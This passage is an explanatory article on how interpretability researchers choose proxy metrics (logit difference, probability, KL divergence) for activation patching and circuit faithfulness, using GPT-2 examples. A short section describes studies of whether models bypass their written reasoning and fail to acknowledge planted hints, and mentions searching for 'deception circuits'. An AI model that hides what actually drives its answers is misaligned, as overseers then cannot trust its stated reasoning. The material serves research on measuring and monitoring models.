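# Proxy metrics and model behavior in interpretability research

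## What proxy metrics are and where they enter a claim

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained machine-learning models. Its largest current strand, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the internal computations that produce a model's behavior. Papers in this field tend to end with a statement about what a language model does, such as picking the right name, refusing a dangerous request or flattering the user. The measurement behind that statement is often narrower. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many studies take the next word a model predicts as a sign of its behavior, for instance a "yes" or a "no" after a malicious request. This measurement can be made without reading the model's full answer.

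A proxy metric is a quantity that researchers compute from a model's outputs or internal state and report in place of a behavioral outcome. The behavioral outcome is what the model does in use, such as the text it writes, the answer it gives or whether it refuses. Whether the two agree closely is an empirical question, and the answer differs from case to case.

### From a prompt to written text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. Researchers call these intermediate vectors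 activations. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Interpretability researchers still use it because it is small enough to analyze in detail.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix that yields one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. That raw score is the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

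$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}(t)}}{\sum_{v} e^{\text{logit}(v)}}$$

The softmax denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when two tokens are compared. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) shows algebraically that the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. A logit difference therefore determines the ratio of the two probabilities but not how large either one is.

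In the last step, the software around the model turns the probabilities into text. It either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), then appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. An answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these passes, and an early choice of token can change everything after it. A researcher can measure at any point in this process, but the user sees only the final text.

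### The main tools

A probe is a small classifier, often logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, such as the sentiment of a sentence or whether a statement is true. High accuracy shows that the property is decodable at that point in the network, but later layers may never use it, as Barez and colleagues stress.

In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one activation with its saved counterpart. If the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" shift, the overwritten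 activation carries information about the landmark. Ablation is a blunter intervention that replaces an activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to remove whatever information was there.

Researchers usually use patching and ablation to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components that they claim carries out a given task. To test a proposed circuit, they ablate everything outside it and measure what fraction of the full model's score on a chosen metric remains. This fraction is the circuit's faithfulness.

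Researchers use steering vectors more to control models than to explain them. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations during a run to change what the model does. Researchers often compute one by taking the average activation over examples of a wanted behavior and subtracting the average over examples of the unwanted one.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept a person could recognize.

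### From a claim to a number

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) sets out the workflow that earlier circuit papers had followed more or less by habit. Researchers notice a behavior, build a set of prompts that brings it out, choose a metric, decide which units to divide the model into, and patch until only the necessary units remain. They then write a sentence saying what they found, a step that is easy to overlook because it involves no computation. Each of these steps can weaken the connection between the claim and the measured number, as one example shows.

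Take the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary".

**Naming the behavior.** *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) named the behavior it studied indirect object identification, which means predicting whichever of the two names in a sentence is not the subject of the last clause. They chose it because the definition is crisp, but it is much narrower than "the model keeps track of who receives what". Conmy and colleagues mention in a footnote that they use "behavior" and "task" interchangeably, as does most of the field. But a task in this sense is whatever a particular set of prompts exercises, and a reader who sees "behavior" may well imagine something broader.

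**Choosing the prompts.** Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They used only single-token names, so the first token is the whole answer. When answers are longer, as with the country names in *Beyond Patching* (2026), the score covers only the first token.

Patching also needs a contrasting prompt, and the choice of contrast determines which components the experiment can find. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses who gets the milk and keeps everything else the same, so a patch between the two versions picks out components that track the recipient. It misses components that handle both versions alike, such as one that only registers that a name comes next. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones removes the repetition the task depends on and, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, reveals the full set of relevant components.

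**Choosing where to measure.** Researchers measure the output at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token, but they have many options inside the model. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026), which reuses the task, searches twelve layers of twelve heads at four token positions (576 candidates). Such a search cannot find components or positions it leaves out. Wang and colleagues also searched only attention heads, although they found that GPT-2 small fails the task altogether without the MLPs after the first layer. Their circuit explains what the heads do, given that the MLPs are running.

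The standard metric is the logit of the correct name, "Mary", minus the logit of the wrong name, "John". Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues reported a mean logit difference of 3.56, a higher logit for the correct name 99.3% of the time, and a mean probability of 49% for the correct name.

These figures describe the same model on the same prompts but leave rather different impressions. On a prompt that sits exactly at the averages, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56), so "John" gets roughly 1.4%. About half of the probability goes to tokens that are neither name. The model will almost certainly write "Mary" with greedy decoding, but only about half the time with sampling. The logit difference doesn't measure the probability of other tokens, because it compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) scores GPT-2 small on the same task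 by what it writes. The model produces three tokens greedily, and the result counts as a success only if the first word matches the right name. A continuation that starts with "the" fails by that rule, even though the logit difference could strongly favor the right name.

**Stating the conclusion.** Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. With all other heads ablated, the mean logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which the paper describes as the circuit achieving 87% of the model's performance. More precisely, the 26 heads reproduce 87% of the average gap between two logits, on sentences from 15 templates, while the remaining heads are held at their average values. "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with these 26 heads" is a much larger claim. The field's vocabulary makes it easy to substitute the larger claim for the measured result. For example,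 *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* calls the gap between the two logits its "behavioral readout", which is accurate only if the gap tracks what the model writes.

### Metric to behavior, metric to mechanism

The larger claim combines two inferences that need different evidence. The first is that a model with a higher score will act differently in use. The second is that the score shows the mechanism behind the model's behavior. People often argue for one and believe they have established both.

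Wang and colleagues' results offer a small test of inferring behavior from a metric. Their circuit relies on spotting the repeated name, so they inserted a middle sentence that repeats the other one ("Mary had a good day"). The mean logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of prompts on which the wrong name outscored the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The metric correctly fell as the model got worse at the task. But an average of 1.23 is still well above zero, and that average alone gives little sign that the model ranks the names wrongly on almost one prompt in four.

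In the control condition, the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.55 to 3.64, but the probability of the correct name rose from 49% to 59%. Anyone sampling text from the model would see the correct name noticeably more often.

The inference from metric to mechanism can fail even when the inference from metric to behavior holds. In this circuit, three "name mover" heads write the answer by copying the remaining name to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had done little of the copying before took it over. The damaged model still preferred the right name by nearly the old margin, so the score measured its behavior accurately. But anyone who took the small drop as a measure of the three heads' importance would wrongly conclude that the main route to the answer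 in the intact model hardly matters.

More recent work shows that the two kinds of success can diverge systematically. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits in pretrained language models. They computed a faithfulness score for each circuit, based on how far its output distribution lay from the full model's, and separately checked how well its answers reproduced the model's behavior on unseen prompts. Among circuits produced by four automatic search methods, the circuit with the worse answers received the better faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Researchers use that score to decide which circuit to present as the explanation. Reproducing the model's answers doesn't prove that a circuit is the right mechanism, since two different computations can produce the same output, but the right mechanism should reproduce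 them.

### Why researchers use proxies anyway

One could avoid the metric-to-behavior problem by always measuring the text. Mostly this is impractical, and for some purposes it would be worse.

The most obvious reason to use a proxy metric is that it takes little time and computation. The search algorithm of Conmy and colleagues works backward through the connections between a model's components, about 32,000 in GPT-2 small, and reruns the model to test whether each connection can be removed. Every rerun produces logits immediately, and subtracting one from another takes almost no computation. Generating full answers at each step and having a person or a second model grade them would take far more time and computation.

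The better reason to use the logit difference is that it is sensitive to small effects. Most components contribute a little, and few decide an answer alone. Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 3.5 logits and removing a head reduces that lead by 0.5. The model still answers "Mary", so accuracy doesn't change, but the logit difference shows the head's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this sensitivity crucial during exploration. They are more relaxed about all-or-nothing measures when confirming a finished hypothesis, and concede that accuracy is in some sense what one cares about. The drawback of a metric this sensitive is that it also picks up many effects that never change the written answer.

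Then there is attribution, the business of dividing credit among components. The final vector is a sum of the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, plus the original embedding. Write these terms as $c_1, c_2, \dots$, and let $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ be the vectors that the model uses to read off the two logits. Leaving aside a normalization step before the output,

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \sum_i (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot c_i$$

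so each component has its own additive share of the total. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by one. It adds exactly one to Mary's lead, whatever the other components are doing. A probability doesn't split up this way, because softmax bends the sum, and a written answer doesn't split up at all.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models distinguish living from non-living things, took more care than most in choosing a metric. It compared several and settled on an average logit difference, which captured the contrast over the whole word list, stayed stable across models and avoided the compression of values that the study found with probabilities. These are sensible reasons, but they concern the quality of the measurement, not what the models would write.

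### Proxy metrics and proxy models

Interpretability researchers also use "proxy" in a second sense. A proxy model is a simpler or more readable network that they build to approximate the original model and study in its place. Barez and colleagues describe one such method, Circuit Tracer, which replaces the model's MLPs with networks of sparse, nameable features, keeps the original attention computation, and traces how the features influence one another on a given prompt. The proxy model may reach the same output through a different computation, so if researchers search it for a "deception circuit" and find none, the original may still have one.

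A researcher can use a proxy metric while studying the real network, but the metric may not track the network's behavior. Many studies use both a proxy metric and a replacement for some or all of the model. A researcher who traces a circuit in a replacement model and scores it by logit difference has to show that the replacement computes as the original does and that the logit difference tracks the text the original generates. An SAE involves both, because its reconstruction of the activations replaces part of the model, and the reconstruction error is a proxy metric for how much of the model's behavior is preserved.

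## Choosing an output metric for a patching experiment

A patching experiment produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. To compare components, the researcher has to reduce those logits to a single number. There are several common ways to do this, and they can pick out different components from the same runs.

The experiment consists of three runs. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt that it answers correctly, such as the one about John, Mary and the milk. In the corrupted run, it reads an altered prompt with a different answer, such as one with "Mary" in place of the second "John". The patched run repeats one of these with an activation copied in from the other. Copying from clean to corrupted (denoising) shows whether the activation is sufficient to restore the original behavior. Copying from corrupted to clean (noising) shows whether it is necessary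 for that behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one brings the behavior back, but damaging one changes nothing. The formulas below assume denoising.

### Five metrics

Write $r$ for the right answer to the clean prompt ("Mary") and $r'$ for the right answer to the corrupted one ("John").

| Metric | Definition | Main point in its favor |
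|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether $r$ has the highest logit | Closest to the answer a user would see |
| Probability | $P(r)$ | Reads directly as how often sampling would produce $r$ |
| Log probability | $\log P(r)$ | Shows proportional changes even in very unlikely answers |
| Logit difference | $\text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(r')$ | Cancels anything that moves both answers equally |
| KL divergence | $D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \parallel P)$ | Covers the whole output, with no answer tokens to choose |

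The KL divergence compares the clean run's distribution with that of another run, token by token:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \parallel P) = \sum_v P_{\text{clean}}(v) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(v)}{P(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For the other four metrics, the effect of a patch is the patched run's score minus the corrupted run's score. For KL, it is the corrupted run's score minus the patched run's, because a lower value means a closer match to the clean run.

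Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made the first systematic comparison of these choices. Their main argument for the logit difference uses a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head helps the model predict a name but doesn't help it pick Mary over John, so it shouldn't count as part of the mechanism that does. On this task, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" an average probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%. If a head added 2 to both logits and left the others unchanged, the probability of "Mary" would rise to 86%. The probability metric would make that head look very important, but the logit difference wouldn't change.

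### Normalizing the logit difference

A raw change of 1.5 in the logit difference means little without knowing how far apart the clean and corrupted runs were. Researchers therefore usually report

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calls both the metric and this normalization standard. The same formula works for any pair of tokens. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a study of how models attribute claims to retrieved documents, applies it to the logit of an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, minus the logit of a full stop.

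One way to misread the scale is to assume the wrong convention. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, uses noising by default, and a score of 1.0 means that the patch completely removed the model's preference. A reader who assumes denoising would think the same score means that the patch completely restored the preference.

Small denominators are a more serious problem. If the logit difference changes by only 0.2 between the clean and corrupted runs, a patch that shifts it by 0.3 scores 150%, and a few such prompts can dominate an average. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) filters out such prompts, which left 229 of 256 prompt pairs in one task. *How Do LLMs Cite?* keeps only examples on which the two runs have clear and opposite preferences. Both filters are reasonable, but the resulting score describes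 the prompts on which the model was decisive, so a paper should report how many it dropped.

Dividing by a small probability exaggerates the differences between layers. Zhang and Nanda examined a metric from earlier work on arithmetic in GPT-J, which divides the increase in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. This denominator is usually tiny when the corrupted prompt is a different sum, and it caused much of the extremely sharp peak at certain layers in the published plots.

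Even with a healthy denominator, a patch can score well by doing damage. Suppose that in the corrupted run John's logit is 8 and Mary's is 4, so the logit difference is −4, and that in the clean run it is +4. A patch that disrupts the model cuts John's logit to 5 and leaves Mary's at 4. The logit difference is now −1, and the recovery is

$$\frac{-1 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = \frac{3}{8} = 37.5\%$$

This patch restored no information about Mary. The corrupted model was confident in "John", so almost any damage lowers John's logit and raises the logit difference. If the probability that "John" loses goes to unrelated words, Mary's probability doesn't rise. Heimersheim and Nanda flag this false positive as the main flaw of logit difference, the metric they otherwise prefer. They recommend also looking at the two answers separately, which takes one extra line of code.

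### How the same push registers on each metric

The logit difference is only approximately a sum of the components' separate contributions. Before computing the logits, the model normalizes the final vector by its overall size, so one large contribution changes the scale of all the others. Later layers also take a patched component's output as input, so patching it may change their contributions too.

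Researchers can separate a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does this by replacing a component's corrupted output with its clean one just before the final normalization, so the change doesn't pass through any later layers. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies a transformer trained on a problem about elliptic curves, measures the effect of patching with a normalized logit difference and also splits the logit difference into a term for each head and MLP. The heads together account for less than 15% of the variance in the logits.

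The sensitivity of probability and log probability depends heavily on the starting probability $P$ of $r$. If the logit of $r$ rises by a small amount, the logit difference rises by the same amount, $\log P$ rises by $(1-P)$ times that amount, and $P$ rises by $P(1-P)$ times that amount. When $P$ is 0.99, both $\log P$ and $P$ rise by only about 1% as much as the logit difference. When $P$ is 0.0025, $\log P$ rises by almost as much as the logit difference, but $P$ rises by only about 0.25% as much.

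The table shows, for three starting points, what happens when a component adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer. The example has only two possible answers, so the log-odds equal the logit difference.

| Probability before and after | Change in logit difference | Change in log probability | Change in probability | KL between before and after | Does the top answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
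| 0.25% → 1.8% | +2 | +1.98 | +1.6 points | 0.011 nats | No |
| 27% → 73% | +2 | +1.00 | +46 points | 0.46 nats | Yes |
| 95% → 99.3% | +2 | +0.04 | +4.3 points | 0.056 nats | No |

The component does the same thing in each row, but a researcher who plots probability would call it decisive in the middle row and negligible in the top one.

Heimersheim and Nanda show the effect in a real model, GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". As they patch successive layers, the rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and is flat elsewhere. Probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Both probability and log probability level off after that. A researcher who plotted only one of these metrics might conclude that the model looks up the city at layer 15 or at layer 17, depending on the metric.

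On some datasets, low probabilities are too common for probability to be a usable metric. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments in language models, uses logits for this reason. The model gave "Acceptable" a probability below 10% on 59% of the study's examples, so most patches would have barely changed the probability.

Probability can also miss components that suppress the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads on the indirect object task, called negative name movers, which counteract the heads that promote the right name. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run should lower the right name's probability, but that probability cannot fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, the corrupted run gave the right name 3% on average, so no patch could score below −0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean,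 which put the negative threshold at about −0.027. One of the suppressing heads scored −0.022, so it was not detected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability in the corrupted run fell to 0.05%, and the probability metric missed both heads. They could still detect both with the logit difference, because logits have no lower bound.

Accuracy can exaggerate a component's role as well as hide it. If the corrupted run has a logit difference of −2.5 and three components each add 1 when restored, restoring any one of them leaves the wrong name on top, so a one-at-a-time sweep scored by accuracy gives all three a zero. If the corrupted run starts at −0.5 instead, restoring any one of them flips the answer, and each appears to be the whole explanation, even though it contributes the same amount as before. Averaging over many prompts reduces the problem,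 since different prompts sit at different distances from the threshold, but doesn't remove it if most prompts are far from the threshold on the same side.

### What changes when only the metric changes

These arguments are about arithmetic, and they could be right but matter little in practice. Zhang and Nanda tested this by rerunning several published analyses with different metrics and two ways of corrupting the prompt. One, token replacement, swaps a key word for a similar one. The other adds random noise to the vectors that represent the key words.

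To study factual recall, researchers built 145 pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL at every token position, five neighboring layers at a time. An influential 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, which used noise and the probability metric, had proposed that models retrieve a fact at the last token of its subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower".

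Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference. A researcher using the same model and the same facts could therefore report that the effect at the last token is much larger than at the middle tokens, slightly larger, or smaller. The probability figures fit that metric's known tendency to exaggerate effects in the middle of its range. A large part of the apparent concentration at the last token depends on how one measures it, though this doesn't prove the 2022 hypothesis wrong.

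They then looked for important attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, corrupting the second mention of the subject and averaging over 500 prompts. Heads are labeled by layer number, then head number, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
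| Token replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Token replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

With token replacement, the metrics agree on everything except one suppressing head. With noise, they disagree more, and head 0.10 appears harmful under two of them, although Zhang and Nanda cite earlier evidence that it helps. They suspect that noise pushes the model into a state that never occurred in training. On this task, the corruption method mattered at least as much as the metric, and a good metric couldn't correct for a bad corruption method.

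All six combinations also miss two of the three name movers, the heads that write the answer. The researchers detected those two when they corrupted the other two names instead. When they did this with token replacement, the logit difference identified all three name movers and both suppressing heads. KL identified the three name movers but neither suppressing head, and probability identified only one name mover.

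These results may overstate the logit difference's advantage. Zhang and Nanda compare detections with the circuit of Wang and colleagues, who used the logit difference to find it, so the comparison favors that metric. Zhang and Nanda also test only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They recommend the logit difference in general, consider KL reasonable for circuit discovery, and advise against probability.

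The largest effects tend to remain when the metric changes. On a task where a small model completes Python documentation, heads 3.0 and 3.6 ranked highest under nearly every combination, and an earlier manual analysis had also found them central. The results differed in which less important heads they included. It is therefore safer to claim that one component matters a great deal than to claim that a list of important components is complete.

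### The case for KL divergence

Unlike Zhang and Nanda, Conmy and colleagues judged KL divergence the least flawed of the several metrics they tried in their automatic circuit search, and they urged more researchers to use it. KL needs no list of right and wrong tokens, so it applies to any next-token prediction task. Their stronger argument is about what happens when an algorithm optimizes the metric.

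A search that maximizes the logit difference can produce a circuit that does the task better than the full model. In one experiment on the indirect object task, the full model had a logit difference of 4.11 on the prompts used, and the search found some circuits that exceeded 15. Such a circuit is a poor description of the model. Minimizing KL divergence from the full model's output avoids this problem because it penalizes any departure from that output, including one that improves task performance.

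This also explains why the logit difference can reveal suppressing heads in one experiment and miss them in another. Zhang and Nanda praise the metric for detecting these heads, while Conmy and colleagues report that a search that maximizes it never found them at any setting. A researcher who patches one head at a time sees a negative effect and can record it. The search algorithm removes the head because the score improves without it.

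The algorithm could instead try to match the model's logit difference, but Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. In one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, above and below the target. Whether the algorithm kept a component then depended on which side of the target the logit difference was on, and therefore on the order in which the algorithm tested the components.

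They also compared metrics by how well the search recovered connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand. They scored recovery as the area under a curve, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On the indirect object task, their algorithm scored 0.869 with KL and 0.589 with the task's own metric. On a task about which years come later than a given year, the scores were 0.853 and 0.461. On the Python task they were nearly equal (0.982 and 0.972). But KL's advantage depended on the algorithm. A different method, which ranks components by an importance score, did slightly better with the task metric on all three tasks (0.836 against 0.789 on indirect objects).

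The Python task also shows that a search can reduce KL without preserving the behavior. One circuit found using KL had 34 connections and a mean logit difference of −1.7, compared with +0.48 for the full model, so on average it favored the wrong variable name. A circuit found using the logit difference had 98 connections, a logit difference of +0.32 and a lower KL than the first circuit. The comparison is uneven because the circuits differ in size, and a larger circuit from the KL search (258 connections) did favor the right name. But measuring only how closely the small circuit matched hand-drawn ones would not have shown that it couldn't do the task.

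Heimersheim and Nanda's reply is that KL also tracks a great deal of variation that the researcher doesn't care about. An identity in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) makes it possible to put numbers on this. Let $A$ be the set of answer tokens, and let $p_A$ be the probability they receive together before the intervention. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}} = K_M + p_A K_A + (1 - p_A) K_R$$

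Here $K_M$ measures the change in the answer tokens' total probability, $K_A$ the change in how they share that total, and $K_R$ the change among all the other tokens. On GPT-2 small's average prompt, the two names together get about half of the probability. A patch that only lowers the logit difference from 3.56 to 2.56 adds about 0.009 nats to the KL divergence. A patch that leaves both names' probabilities unchanged but redistributes probability among the other tokens, with a $K_R$ of 0.4, adds 0.2 nats. Measured by KL, the second patch has over 20 times the effect of the first, even though only the first changes the model's preference between the two names.

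*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of which numbers models prefer when any number would do, notes that a large shift in log-odds can add little KL divergence if it affects tokens the model almost never writes. This may suit a researcher who cares about the model's likely output, but it is a drawback when the aim is to find a mechanism that happens to have little effect on the output for the prompts being tested.

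A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that the top answer stays the same. If the probabilities of two candidates go from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), the top answer flips, but the KL is only 0.0008 nats. If they go from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.6, 0.4), the top answer stays the same, but the KL is 0.46 nats, more than 500 times as large. Only the first change affects the text under greedy decoding, while the second has a far larger effect under sampling. Whether KL or a change in the top answer better reflects behavior therefore depends on how people run the model.

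### Where KL breaks down

KL also fails with attribution patching, a shortcut many researchers use because patching thousands of connections one by one is slow. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in an activation by the metric's gradient, which is the rate at which the metric responds to small changes in that activation. KL is at its minimum of zero on the unpatched clean run, so its gradient there is also zero, and every connection gets an estimated effect of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes this problem and uses the task-specific metrics instead.

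*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) avoids this problem by averaging the gradient over a series of blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, where KL has a nonzero gradient. *Beyond Patching* describes the resulting KL variant as a good match for circuit evaluation, which often uses KL too. But when the search and the evaluation use the same metric, the evaluation also misses whatever that metric fails to capture.

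The same averaging helps with log probability, whose gradient is close to zero whenever the model is already sure of the right answer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses the log probability of the correct answer, warns that the single-gradient estimate is unreliable wherever the gradient is close to zero.

KL can also become infinite. In theory softmax gives every token some probability, but computers round very small numbers down to zero. If the clean run gives a token any probability and the patched run gives it zero, the formula divides by zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this problem in the model Pythia-160M, even at high numerical precision. The paper presents results using logit or probability differences instead, and reports that its KL experiments led to the same conclusions.

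KL divergence can be misleading even when it is far from infinite. Suppose the clean run assigns 99.9% probability to the right answer and 0.1% to the only alternative. Reducing the logit difference by 3 produces a KL divergence of 0.016 nats, while reducing it by 10 produces 3.1 nats, almost 200 times as much for a reduction about three times as large. When a model is nearly certain, most interventions produce very little KL divergence, and the few that overturn the answer dominate the average.

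In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) studied whether models use the reasoning they write before an answer. They blocked the answer from drawing directly on the prompt, leaving it only the written reasoning, and computed the KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without the block. A high KL should mean that the model had bypassed its reasoning. But when they tested a model that they had trained to repair buggy code and that had become almost certain of its answers, the KL depended strongly on how spread out the answer distribution was without the block, and the direction of this effect was inconsistent. A gradient-based measure varied much more smoothly over the same range.

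In another test, Jia and colleagues removed the answer's access to the reasoning and expected a larger KL from the model that relied on it more. Four judge models had found that Qwen3-8B openly acknowledged a planted hint in 89.4% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. KL ranked the two models in the opposite order, and the difference was statistically significant. Jia and colleagues don't attribute this reversal to the models being nearly certain of their answers, and a comparison of two models is weak support for a general conclusion. They keep KL as a secondary measure, useful when a model's weights are unavailable. These experiments mask attention instead of patching activations, but they use the same metric, and patching experiments often use prompts chosen because the model is sure of the answer.

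### Choosing for a particular experiment

Heimersheim and Nanda's advice depends on the experiment's purpose. For exploratory patching, where researchers try components one at a time, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend at least one metric that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. In confirmatory patching, where researchers test a finished circuit, the expected answer is close to a yes or no, so all reasonable metrics, including accuracy, should agree. If they don't, the circuit probably needs more work.

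Metrics take little computation, so there is little reason to use only one. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a table with a row for each patch and a column for each metric. When the metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning* uses two metrics for multiple-choice questions. It records whether a patch ranks the correct option first of the four, and how much the correct option's logit changes relative to the average change across the options. A metric based on the correct option's logit alone would not detect a component that helps only by lowering the logits of the wrong options.

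Internal and output metrics sometimes agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) ranked the components of Llama-3.1-8B by how much a patch changed an internal vector, then repeated the ranking with KL divergence on the output. The maps of important heads and neurons were nearly identical. The comparison covers one task and relies on comparing heatmaps by eye, so it supports little beyond that paper's choice of metric.

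Many tasks have no single right token, so researchers have to decide how to combine several. *Rule vs. Consequence* adds up the probabilities of four approving tokens ("Acceptable", "Yes" and their lowercase forms), does the same for four disapproving ones, and takes the difference of the logarithms. This gives the most weight to the tokens the model is most likely to write. The metric is no longer exactly additive, because the probabilities are summed before the logarithm is taken.

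*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, by contrast, averages logits over many nouns. It tests whether a model predicts a person or a thing after a phrase such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which hundreds of nouns could complete. Its metric is the average logit of about 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of about 450 nouns for things (the exact numbers vary by model). Averaging keeps the additive property but weights every noun equally, so after "The ship was maneuvered by the", a rise in the logit of "lawyer" counts as much as the same rise for "captain".

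Because of this risk of dilution, the study also tested a version that averages only the highest-scoring nouns in each group, and a difference in average probability. It compared how well each metric separated the two kinds of sentence in four models.

The researchers' choice of the full average affected every later step. A sentence pair counted as a success if the average logit difference was positive for the sentence that called for a person and negative for the one that called for a thing. Guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and GPT-2 succeeded on 4,721 of 9,532, or 49.5%. The other three models scored between 45% and 50%. The researchers kept only the successes, so each model had 100% accuracy on the remaining data by construction. They used the same average to search for the circuit and to score it. A different metric would have selected different sentences and possibly different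 components.

A metric can also score the wrong tokens. In one experiment, *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* asked a model whether a value exceeded a threshold and scored the logits of "Yes" and "No". Those logits didn't follow the distribution that the correct calculation gives, although copying over the final hidden state reproduced the source run's output as it should. The patch had worked, but a yes-or-no question was a poor way to read the model's estimate, so the paper switched to having the model continue a sequence.

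For longer answers, researchers can compare whole texts. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) subtracts the log probability of a response that people rejected from that of one they preferred, and measures how the difference changes when it copies a layer's activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. This resembles a logit difference, but the softmax denominators no longer cancel after the first differing word, because the model is then predicting from two different contexts. The components' contributions therefore don't add up to the total as simply as they do for a single token. The metric covers every word of both responses, but the researchers supplied those responses, and the model might write neither of them.

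## Judging circuit and localization scores

A patching sweep scores one component at a time, while circuit papers give a whole set of components a single faithfulness score. That score depends on the circuit and also, often heavily, on what the researchers did to the rest of the model.

### Computing a faithfulness score

Wang and colleagues' 87% for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small came from four steps:

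1. Run the full model on every prompt and record the logit difference between the right and the wrong name.
2. Build a reference set from the same sentence templates, with three unrelated names in each sentence, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Average each attention head's output over this set, separately for each token position.
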